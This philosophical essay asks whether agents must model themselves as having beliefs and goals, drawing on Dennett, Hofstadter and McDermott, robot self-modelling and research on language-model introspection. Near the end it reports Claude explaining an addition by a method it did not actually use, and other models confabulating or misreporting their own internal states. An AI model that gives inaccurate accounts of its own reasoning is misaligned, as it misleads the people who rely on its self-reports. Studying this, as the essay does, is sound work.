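Dennett argued in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" that patterns above the level of atoms can be real and not just convenient fictions. On his view, a pattern is present in data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every bit, even if the description is not perfectly accurate. By this standard, a simplified description of the robot can capture a real pattern even though the robot could have chosen a different description.

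One of his main examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A *glider* is a shape of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict where it will be after 4,000 steps, one can update the whole grid 4,000 times or just move the glider 1,000 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut gives the right answer until the glider hits something, and until then the description of the glider is closed in the sense used here.

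Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler with more exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. If both patterns predict well enough to be useful, he saw no further fact about which is correct. He applied this to beliefs as part of his case for the intentional stance. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that the observer chooses whether to interpret a system as having particular beliefs, but that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

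Some researchers require more of a higher level than closure. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) argues that closure shows only that a higher level is consistent with the level below, not that it adds anything to what the system causes. One of its examples is a simplified description that is fully consistent with the details but contributes nothing causally. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, another way to define emergence.

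This objection matters to someone who wants to know whether the battery level causes the robot to turn back in some way that its atoms do not. It matters much less for self-prediction, because the robot can use the battery level to forecast its behaviour either way. The robot can choose which questions to ask about itself, but that choice does not affect whether a grouping is closed. In the four-state system, for example, the number of a state is not enough to predict the next number, whichever questions are asked.

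## Whether an agent must describe itself as having a mind

The robot can describe itself by its circuits, its program or its list of errands, and each description is simple enough to use. It can also describe itself as believing that a bridge is open, wanting to reach the customer and choosing a route. According to the mind claim, a system that reasons about its own reasoning must use terms like these.

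### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the design no longer helps and one has to go back to physics.

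The *intentional stance* has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are mostly truths that matter to it and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with such things as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

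Dennett counts any system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail as a true believer. He applies the strategy to chess computers, thermostats and even clams, which stay shut while they "believe" there is danger. But a clam that meets this standard doesn't support the mind claim, because that claim is about what an agent's self-model has to contain, and the clam doesn't apply the strategy to itself.

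The standard also leaves out feelings. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, Ismael separates what mental states do between sensing and movement from the question of what it is like to be in them, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. She argues that physics can study the first without settling the second. The mind claim can be judged the same way, since a robot could describe itself as believing that the bridge is open whether or not it feels anything.

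### What the Martians miss

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's reply to the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to his view. The objection is as follows. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every particle in a human body. They can forecast the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without ever thinking of anybody as wanting to buy or sell. If they can predict people without attributing beliefs to them, perhaps beliefs exist only for observers as limited as we are.

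Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is objectively real. They see a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or that somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market.

He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles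 from the house, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

The human can ignore the braking because Mr Gardner will adjust to most of what happens on the way. If one road is closed he will take another, and if the first shop has no wine he will probably try a second. His movements depend on all these details, but his aim stays the same. A description of his aim and what he knows about the roads is therefore nearly closed, meaning that the human can use it to predict his arrival without knowing the rest of his microstate. It is not perfectly closed, because he might have an accident.

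The example shows that predicting behavior from beliefs and desires takes less work and picks out a real pattern. It doesn't show that prediction requires them, since the Martian gets the right answer without them. But Dennett adds that the Martians would have to treat themselves as intentional systems. This is plausible, because a Martian who enters a predicting contest has to distinguish his forecast from the event and want the two to match.

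### Predicting oneself

When Mr Gardner tells his wife that he will be home within the hour, his forecast, unlike the eavesdroppers', rests largely on his own decision to drive home. He lacks the time and machinery to use the Martian's method, and he doesn't need to gather evidence about what he wants and then infer that he will probably drive home. He should still take his record into account if he has been late every night this week.

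Step 2 of the intentional stance changes too. An observer can explain why Mr Gardner drove to a closed shop by attributing a false belief to him. He can't explain his own trip this way while he still has the belief. If someone asks whether he believes the shop is open, he thinks about its hours and gives the same answer he would give if asked whether it is open. He can admit that some of his beliefs are probably false, but once he identifies one as false, he stops believing it.

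He can still take the intentional stance towards his past and future self, explaining yesterday's detour by what he believed then, or guessing that he will want coffee at four. But he learns little from taking it towards his present self that he doesn't get by thinking about the shop directly. Dennett's case for describing others as having minds therefore applies only partly to oneself, and the claim that an agent must describe itself as having a mind needs its own arguments.

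### A brain that sees only its symbols

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offers one in his book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). It starts from how brains perceive things:

1. A brain perceives by sorting what it meets into categories. For each one it has a *symbol*, a large pattern of neural activity that stands for something such as dogs or birthdays.
2. The brain also perceives the creature it belongs to, and builds a symbol for it. This symbol grows unusually rich because the creature is always there to observe.
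3. The brain has no view of its own neurons, so it never finds them when it looks for the causes of what it does.
4. It finds only symbols, such as a wish for milk and a belief that the shop has some.
5. It therefore concludes that an "I" with wishes and beliefs makes the body move. Each time the body then does what the "I" decided, the conclusion gets stronger.

Hofstadter calls this a strange loop, because the symbol for the self helps produce the behaviour that the brain then perceives as the self's doing. He compares the "I" to a marble he once thought he felt in a box of envelopes. He was feeling many layers of paper and glue, which seemed like a marble when he squeezed them together.

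Step 3 is true of people, but it need not be true of every possible agent. Engineers could give a robot a continuous readout from its circuits. The readout would be incomplete, for the reasons Breuer and others gave, but it might well show that a faulty memory cell had turned the robot back. So the argument explains very well why people see themselves as they do, but it gives a designer only a weak reason to make a robot see itself the same way.

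Reviewers disputed another claim in the book, that thoughts push neurons around, which philosophers call *downward causation*. Hofstadter supports the claim with an imaginary network of dominoes that tests whether 641 is a prime number. One domino will fall only if the network finds a divisor, and it stays standing. One explanation is that the domino next to it didn't fall, but Hofstadter prefers the explanation that 641 is prime. He thinks a belief can explain the firing of neurons in the same way.

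The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had already given a general argument against this kind of claim. If the neighbouring dominoes fully account for whether each domino falls, primeness has no further effect. Similarly, if neurons account for every movement of the hand, a belief either is some activity of the neurons or has no effect of its own.

Hofstadter can keep his explanation without claiming that primeness exerts a force of its own. The domino would fall if the network tested 642 but stay standing if it tested any other prime, so primeness explains which changes would have made a difference. The stockbroker's decision explains the movement of his fingers in the same way. An agent that wants to understand or change its own behaviour can use such an explanation without believing that its wishes exert a force that physics leaves out.

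### A robot next to a bomb

The computer scientist Drew McDermott bases his argument on how a decision must appear in the decider's own model. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, he imagines a robot that predicts the future with a causal model of its surroundings, in which the symbol R stands for the robot. The robot is next to a bomb with a lit fuse, and no action on its list would move it away, so the model predicts that the bomb will destroy R. Because the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, it replaces its list of actions and rolls out of the room.

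From outside, this is an ordinary chain of causes from perception to prediction to a change of plan. But the prediction is a link in that chain, and the robot's own model produces it. McDermott says the model can't represent the chain accurately because it would have to include a complete model of itself, which he calls incoherent. If the robot tries to simulate itself on a faster processor, it reaches the point where the simulated robot looks for a faster processor. If it reads its own program, it comes to the line that tells it to read its program.

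The robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves. McDermott infers that, while working out what R will do, the robot must treat R, unlike every other object, as exempt from causal laws. He thinks free will is nothing more than this, and that people lose it when they stop believing that deliberation makes a difference, as someone who had fallen out of an aeroplane would if they debated whether to go down or up.

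The charge of incoherence is too strong, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own complete text without a regress. But the robot can't, in general, finish an exact simulation of its own decision before making it.

Stenberg (2005), in *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind*, shows that an agent often doesn't need to describe itself as having a mind. His example is a robot, Robbie, in a room with a bomb. Robbie can model a simpler robot, R₀, which sees the bomb, foresees its own destruction and leaves, but does not model any robot that is itself deliberating. R₀ isn't quite like Robbie, because Robbie is modelling R₀. Robbie can then model R₁, which models R₀, then R₂, which models R₁, and so on. None of these is a perfect model of Robbie, but all of them leave the room, so he can use any of them to predict correctly that he will leave.

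The delivery robot that hurries when it predicts it will be late behaves in much the same way. If each new forecast accounts for the robot's response to the previous one, the forecasts are 20, 13.3, 15.6 and 14.8 minutes, converging on the fixed point of 15.

Stenberg then rebuilds the argument with a case in which the series never settles. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about decisions, Robbie sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. He may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A scientist has already used a duplicate of him to predict his choice, and has put the million in the closed box only if she expects him to take that box alone.

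- R₀ has no prediction to work from. Whatever the closed box holds, both boxes together hold $1,000 more, so it takes both.
- R₁ sees that R₀'s choice would earn only $1,000 and that leaving the transparent box would have earned a million. It takes the closed box alone.
- R₂ assumes that the scientist expects what R₁ does, so the million must be there. It takes both.

The robots go on alternating, and Robbie has no reason to pick one of them as his self-model. Stenberg concludes that an agent must be able to decide even when its self-model fails, through some process it can't model. It will see at least those decisions as undetermined, though a more powerful computer could still predict them.

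He concedes that Robbie may be analysing the problem badly. Each robot in the series assumes that the scientist predicted the robot before it, so its reasoning is always based on a prediction one step out of date. If Robbie instead assumes that his duplicate will do whatever he does, the alternation stops and he takes only the closed box. The example therefore shows that one method of self-prediction can fail, but not that some decisions defeat every method.

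A better reason for leaving R's action open is that a forecast of the bomb destroying R is useful only if it can lead the robot to act differently. A robot that took the forecast as a settled fact, like a forecast of rain, would stay where it was. This reason doesn't depend on any regress, and McDermott also relies on it when he says that it would be pointless to control behaviour with a model that didn't make the distinction. But the robot can leave its action open without believing that it is exempt from physics, just as someone solving an equation leaves *x* open until the end without supposing that *x* could have any value.

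McDermott then moves from choices to desires. If the robot regards its action as open, it needs a reason to prefer one action to another. When a second robot asks why it is taking corridor A through a burning house, it can reply that corridor A has less fire. If the second robot asks why it doesn't want to be destroyed, it has no further reason to give. It might say that its makers built it that way, but that would be the cause of the goal, not a reason for having it. McDermott concludes that talk of a robot's desires is not just quaint. This is convincing if a desire is whatever ranks outcomes without relying on a further ranking, a condition that a line of code penalising damage would meet.

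### A robot that needs the word "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) argue that a flexible robot needs a way of thinking of itself that no description can replace. In an example they adapt from the philosopher John Perry, Rudolf Lingens wakes up in the Stanford library with no memory. He reads a complete biography of Rudolf Lingens, including the part about waking up in a library, and feels sorry for the man, but he can't learn from it that he is Lingens. Even a book that described every fact in the history of the world wouldn't help, because he needs something like the red dot on a map that shows where the reader is standing.

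The same could happen in the delivery robot's depot. Suppose a screen lists twenty identical robots and shows that number 7 has almost no charge left. Number 7 could read the screen, know everything about number 7, and still not go to the charger because it doesn't know that it is number 7. Even with a complete list of the robots' microstates, it would need to know which robot it was.

Some agents can do without an "I". A program that reasons about chess needs only "the board" and "the position", because it deals with only one game. A robot built for a narrow job could refer to itself by a built-in description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". But if nothing fit that description, the robot would lose all the knowledge it had gained by locating objects relative to itself. Ismael and Pollock conclude that an agent needs an "I" when many of its goals are about itself and nobody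 can foresee the conditions it will work in.

They find a second need in learning. To discover what it can do, an agent has to notice what happens when it acts, and to distinguish moving its arm from having somebody else move it. They think this requires the agent to detect what it is trying to do. One of their examples is a robot whose processor hangs from the ceiling of a room, with cameras in the corners and hands on small carts that drive around. The robot can see several hands but can't tell by sight alone which are its own. It finds out by sensing its own movements and matching them to the movements it sees. It can then learn that backing a hand up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger".

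The case for an irreplaceable "I" is strong, but a system can refer to itself without describing itself as having a mind. An ordinary computer can refer to itself by the network address 127.0.0.1, which means "this machine" on any machine that uses it, and nobody considers the address a mental term. An agent's need to detect what it is trying to do comes closer to requiring a mental self-description, but the ceiling robot could probably meet that need by comparing a log of the commands it sent with the movements its cameras recorded. Ismael and Pollock themselves allow that an agent can judge that it is trying to do something without knowing what an intention is.

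They themselves conclude that the "I" works perfectly well without referring to anything. They imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks, which would naturally locate itself at an empty point a metre in front of its head. The ceiling robot may get new hands every night and still think of itself as the same robot. Its builders put in circuits and a symbol, but no self for the symbol to stand for. So when the robot thinks "I exist", it is wrong, and they suspect that we are too. This seems too quick, because they allow people to settle by convention whether the pointer on a satellite navigator stands for the device or for its location, but don't explain why a similar convention couldn't let the robot's "I" stand for the robot.

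### Selves at rising levels of abstraction

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, claims that limited resources force an agent to represent itself at increasing levels of abstraction. He attributes this pressure to what he calls *weakness*. An agent that doesn't know what it will face should prefer the rule that fits its experience and excludes the fewest further possibilities. He defines three orders of self and argues that each makes a different kind of behaviour possible.

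A first-order self distinguishes what the agent did from what it observed. Suppose a robot learns better if it knows whether it turned left by itself or somebody pushed it. Then its memory has to record which happened. Bennett proves a general version of this.

A second-order self represents how an audience interprets the agent. In his proof, a speaker has to send a yes or a no to a listener who is equally likely to take messages literally or to reverse their meaning. A speaker that can't learn which kind of listener it has will succeed at most half the time, but one that sends a test message and adjusts to the reply can always succeed. In a simulation with larger codes, speakers that sent two well-chosen test messages communicated successfully 93 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for those that sent none.

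A third-order self binds the agent's future self. In a trust game, the agent can pay to remove its option to exploit a partner. In Bennett's simulations, promises alone earned no trust, while removing the option earned trust in 44 per cent of games with one round at stake and 95 per cent of games with five. When Bennett added honest agents, promises alone also earned trust.

These results are convincing about what information certain tasks require. They don't establish the claim about limited resources, because none of the six theorems limits the agent's memory or computing time. Calling the information a "self" is also partly a matter of definition. A speaker could pass the yes-or-no test by reversing the real message whenever the test message comes back reversed. That rule adapts to the listener without describing anybody's thoughts. Similarly, a robot could bind itself by handing over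 a deposit. Both tasks may require more when the audience is a person, whose misunderstandings are less regular.

### Descriptions between atoms and beliefs

According to all four arguments, a self-model needs something besides a list of atoms. But a program listing, a circuit diagram and a model of the robot's body also leave out almost every atom, and none of them includes beliefs. So the fact that a system can't feasibly simulate itself exactly is not by itself a reason to use mental terms.

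A defender of the mind claim can answer that these descriptions don't help with deliberation. Suppose the robot is choosing a route and consults its own program. It finds a line that selects the route with the lowest expected delay. That line explains how the robot chooses, but the robot has to go back to thinking about the traffic to learn which route that is.

This point about listings is good, but it doesn't bring in beliefs. When the robot goes back to the traffic, it needs estimates of delay for each route and a rule for comparing them. It uses its goals and information without having to describe itself as having them. The same is true of the chess program when it looks for a winning move.

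A second answer is that the listing already contains a goal, because "select the lowest expected delay" states a preference. Design descriptions depend on mental terms more than they appear to, since explaining what a part is for often means explaining what its designer wanted. If this is right, the disagreement is partly about words. Counting a line of code as a goal makes it easier to defend the claim that an agent must describe itself as having a mind, but it also weakens that claim.

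### Useful descriptions that may be false

A mental self-description might be useful to an agent and still be false. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland defend *eliminative materialism*, the view that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory of behaviour. On this view, neuroscience will eventually replace them, as chemistry replaced phlogiston, the substance people once thought burning things gave off. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that this everyday theory of behaviour has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness.

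A popular reply to eliminativists is that they refute themselves by believing that there are no beliefs. This reply assumes the theory in dispute. Churchland compared it to telling someone who denies the existence of a vital spirit that he must be dead because he lacks one.

A better answer is that beliefs are real patterns in the sense of Dennett's *Real Patterns*. This defends their existence as patterns, though not as separate items in the brain. An eliminativist can also accept that agents like us rely on mental terms and still think the terms are false, so eliminativism doesn't contradict the claim that agents must use them.

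Churchland thought that people could learn to describe their own inner states in the terms of neuroscience, much as a trained musician hears the separate notes in a chord that other people hear as one sound. If they could deliberate in those terms as well as they do now, describing themselves as having minds would be a habit rather than a requirement. Nobody has shown that they could. They would still need terms for which of their brain states carry information about the world, which of those are unreliable and which outcomes they are working towards. These terms would have many of the same functions as "belief" and "desire", even if those words were gone.

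### Which description comes first

One essay on an online forum argues that some mental terms are indispensable for another reason: we use them before we can define them physically. People knew water as the stuff in rivers long before chemists identified it as H₂O, and until then they couldn't have replaced the word with a formula. According to the essay, "imagination" is in a similar position today. Even someone who expects an eventual physical definition has to start with the undefined word, or they would have nothing to define.

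A critic replied with a thought experiment set in the Game of Life. Suppose intelligent creatures evolve on the grid while we watch from outside. They talk about their surroundings, consider what might have happened and examine their own thoughts, and we can explain all of it as a mechanism made of cells. Some of them say that no mechanism could explain their experience or free will, and we can see that they are confused. The critic asked why we should think we are any different.

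The author replied that an observer outside the grid sees only which cells are on or off. To find creatures in the grid, or anything those creatures refer to, the observer needs a rule that links patterns of cells to words like "refer", and the observer learned those words from ordinary use, not from the grid.

The critic and the author were partly answering different questions. The critic is right that the creatures need no ingredient beyond the cells, but the author is also right that a complete record of the cells doesn't identify the creatures. Applied to self-models, the reply gives a good reason why people had to start with mental terms, since they had no other way to identify what they were trying to explain. It is a weaker reason for a robot, because its manufacturer can supply the source code, with notes on what each part does, before the robot has described itself at all.

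### Which tasks need mental terms

The strongest version of the mind claim that survives these objections is that some tasks require an agent to describe itself in belief-like and goal-like terms. A term is *belief-like* if it stands for how the agent takes the world to be, and *goal-like* if it stands for what the agent's actions are meant to bring about. An agent needs belief-like terms when it has to treat its own information as something that could be wrong. It needs goal-like terms when it or someone else has to know what it will aim at before anyone can know what it will do. The claim doesn't require the agent to have feelings or to use the ordinary English words for beliefs and goals.

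Many tasks need neither kind of term. The robot can keep its balance with a model of its body, estimate its range from the battery gauge and trace a fault with a circuit diagram. It can use the log of late departures on wet mornings to forecast roughly when it will arrive.

Deliberating requires less self-description than the arguments suggest. To choose a route, the robot has to treat its own action as undecided and rank the outcomes, but it can do this by thinking entirely about roads and parcels. It needs to represent its own goals when they are part of the problem. For example, it may have to decide tonight whether to accept a parcel that it could deliver only by skipping a recharge tomorrow, which depends on what it will prefer when its battery is low. It may also have to decide how long to spend choosing a route by weighing its goals against the time it takes to think about them, as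 Minsky's planner does.

**Correcting beliefs** sometimes requires no self-description, as when error-correcting memory automatically restores a damaged bit. But suppose the robot learns that one of its cameras has been faulty since Sunday. It now has to find everything it accepted because of that camera, including the conclusion that the bridge is open. To do this, it needs a record of what it takes to be true and why, kept separate from the facts about the bridge. If it had only a map showing an open bridge, it could not represent that the map might be mistaken. Such a record represents the robot's beliefs, even if it doesn't label them as beliefs.

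How an agent should explain itself depends on who is asking. A technician may want to know which memory cell failed, while a customer wants to know why her parcel is late. If the robot says "I thought the bridge was open", she learns that it was trying to come and that better information would have helped. She could learn neither from a list of voltages. Putting a goal into words can also change it. Dennett points out that people often have to state a more specific desire than they had, and then want to get exactly what they asked for. Similarly, a robot that has told the customer it will arrive before noon has a deadline it may not have had before.

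Goal-like terms are most clearly useful for **cooperation**, for the same reason that Mrs Gardner could expect her husband. The robot doesn't know which roads will be open, so it can't promise a particular route, but it can promise to deliver the parcel by noon, and the customer can plan around that without knowing the route. To make the promise responsibly, the robot has to predict that it will still be pursuing this goal tomorrow when other errands compete with it. Simpler forms of cooperation don't require this prediction. Two robots can avoid each other at a junction by both keeping to the right, and a deposit that the robot loses if it is late can reassure a customer who doesn't know the robot's goals.

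## What the self-models of people, robots and language models contain

Existing self-models offer a way to check both claims. If the feasibility claim is true, every self-model in use should leave out most of the system it describes. If the mind claim is true, systems that reason about their own reasoning should describe themselves in terms similar to beliefs and goals. People routinely do this, but it might be only a habit, and language models learned to do it from human writing. Robots are a useful comparison because some of their self-models are not based on how people talk.

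### Shoppers who misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, they asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it and gave other reasons.

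Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the shoppers had picked a plausible cause for their choice, using the same everyday theories about people that a bystander would use, rather than observing the actual cause. If so, the shoppers' self-model was simplified, described them in mental terms, and was wrong.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this interpretation in 2014. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it is worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, she will choose the last one, on the right. Position then affects her choice only by setting the order in which she looks at the pairs, and she is close to the truth if she says she was comparing quality. She would also have little reason to suspect the right-hand end in particular. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item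 from Identical Objects*, mention reports of a preference for the middle as well as for the right.

People are probably better at reporting what they are thinking at the moment. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that someone doing a sum aloud can accurately report the intermediate results, though not how she retrieves each one from memory. On this view, a person's self-model contains the results of many mental steps but very little about how the brain carries them out.

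### A self-model that people look through

People rarely notice that they are using a self-model. Metzinger calls this *transparency*, because we look through the model as we look through a window at a bird. Realpe-Gómez describes the rubber-hand illusion, which Metzinger considers consistent with his theory. In this experiment, a volunteer watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand while her own hand, hidden from view, receives the same strokes. After a minute or two, the rubber hand starts to feel like hers.

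A participant in the rubber hand illusion still knows that the hand is rubber, so transparency must concern how things feel rather than what people believe. Expectation may explain part of the effect. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues found that people who respond strongly to suggestion report a stronger illusion. Metzinger's theory is about the whole self, but this experiment reveals only a model of a body with a hand in a particular place.

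Martinez-Saito, in *On-off synecdoche*, also argues that people mistake a simplified self-model for their physical selves. He adds that the brain uses the model only when it helps, which would save effort. This is a theory of consciousness, and most of the experiments that could test it have not yet been done.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain models its own attention, the process by which it strengthens some signals at the expense of others. According to his *attention schema* theory, the brain uses a simplified model of attention to control it, much as it uses a simplified model of the arm to control the arm. The model leaves out the neurons and the competing signals, and represents attention as an inner awareness that takes hold of things. Graziano thinks this is why people say they are aware.

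Some of the evidence comes from people who attend to something without being aware of it. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Peter McCormick, a brief cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other side. People moved their attention to the other side when they noticed the cue, but when they did not notice it, their attention was drawn to the side the cue was on. Graziano argues that without awareness they had no model to use in correcting their attention. But a cue that people fail to notice may also be a weaker signal, which could explain the failure without any model of attention.

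In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial neural network to keep a spotlight of attention on a moving ball. The network learned the task when it had a record of where the spotlight was, and did much worse without one. So a model of attention can be useful, although the experiment doesn't show whether brains have one. The network's model was also very simple, recording a position on a grid and nothing about awareness.

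### Robots that learn their own shape

Engineers can say exactly what a robot's self-model contains. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It started with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together, and it learned in a cycle:

1. The robot moves its motors and records how its body tilts.
2. It generates several candidate models, each with a different arrangement of the parts, and keeps the ones that best explain the readings so far.
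3. It finds a movement for which the candidates predict very different results, makes that movement and returns to step 2.

After 16 movements, the robot used the best candidate model to find a way of walking in simulation, then tried it on the floor. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait. The method found the correct arrangement in only 13 of 30 trials, compared with seven or eight when the robot chose its movements at random.

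In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and two colleagues gave a robot arm a visual self-model. Five depth cameras watched the arm move for about three hours. From the recordings, a neural network learned to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space for any set of joint angles. Its predictions were accurate to about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace, and the arm could use them to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot could also detect damage and update the model.

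More recent systems need less equipment. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published a method that learns a robot's shape and movements from brief video taken with an ordinary camera. The same year, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues at MIT described a network that predicts from a single image of a robot how each visible point would move in response to each motor. It works even for soft robots, which have no rigid joints to model.

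All these self-models describe a robot's body. They leave out its wiring, program and individual atoms, as the feasibility claim predicts, and they contain no beliefs or goals. They are working models at a level of description between atoms and beliefs. They don't refute the mind claim, because most of these robots do nothing like reasoning about their own reasoning.

The four-legged robot comes closest to modeling its own beliefs. It keeps several competing models of itself and acts to find out which are wrong. It therefore treats its own information as fallible, which is one of the tasks that call for belief-like terms. Its list of models, each scored by how well it fits the readings, is arguably a record of what the robot takes to be true. But the robot has no model of that list. It can replace a wrong model of its leg, but it can't represent that it used to be wrong. The engineers reasoned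 about the robot's reasoning when they designed this process.

### How a language model explains a sum

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. It can therefore fluently describe its own thinking, and researchers can compare some of these descriptions with what happens inside the network.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the answer was around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

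Claude's explanation was simple, but it wasn't a simplified account of what the network had done. A useful coarse-graining would have kept the two paths and left out most of the other details. The model probably got its explanation from its training text, which contains many explanations of how to carry the 1 but none of how Claude adds. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also relied on a general theory about people, but unlike Claude, they were the kind of system that theory describes.

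The tracing method captures only part of the computation, as the news summary *Language model mysteries revealed* notes. Other models may also add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers, rather like finding the month six months after August by looking across a circle of months.

### Telling self-knowledge from imitation

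Even if the model had explained the sum correctly, the explanation could have come from human writing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that outputs "I am uncertain about this answer" may only be repeating what people write in such situations. To identify self-knowledge, researchers need tests in which it would produce a different answer from imitation.

You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. A model with privileged access should predict its own states better than another model can from the same outside evidence, so comparing their predictions is one way to test for it.

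Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied this test to 21 models. For several hundred pairs of sentences, they measured how much more probable each model made one sentence than the other, and asked the model which was better English. If models can examine their own knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-twin, such as the same kind of network trained from different random starting values. The models did well on the grammar questions, but their answers matched their own probabilities only weakly, and no better than the similarity between models would predict.

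In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether language models could report their *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models'. Song, Lederman and colleagues compare such a report to that of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter has used on him, and says he has a fever. He may be right, but anyone else could have learned this by reading the same thermometer.

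An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models do have privileged access, because they predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. But those models had received extra training in predicting themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu also object that the study did not sufficiently control for how similar the models were to begin with.

Researchers can also give a model a trait that nobody has written about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. They could not have learned the numbers from human writing, but they may have stored them as facts about themselves during training, without observing their decisions as they made them.

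A more direct method is to change something inside the network while keeping the text the same. If the model's report changes to match, the text can't explain the change.

### Planting a concept in the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method in experiments on Claude models at Anthropic in 2025:

1. Record the network's activity in response to "Tell me about bread", then subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
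2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the bread pattern to the network's activity at one of its layers, the successive stages in which it processes text, while it reads the question and answers.
4. Count the trial as a success only if the model gives a coherent reply, reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and names the concept correctly.

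Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. The publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

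In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had written it. The model's replies normally described the word as an accident. If he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the network's activity before that word, the replies tended to describe it as intentional. The network therefore seems to use its earlier activity to classify a word as intended or accidental, which is a simple kind of self-description in goal-like terms.

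Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report on its own state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The information in it must come from inside the network, not from what the model has already written. The model must also base the report on a representation of the state itself, not just on an urge to say a word such as "bread". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition, and he warns that they may have made up other details in their replies, such as how an injected thought felt.

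### What the models detect

Several experiments in 2026 suggest that models detect less than Lindsey's successful trials seem to show. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't change its activity. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported these trials as injections. Even when the question offered a manipulated prompt as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

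Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation. Injections also made the model more suggestible. With one setting, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

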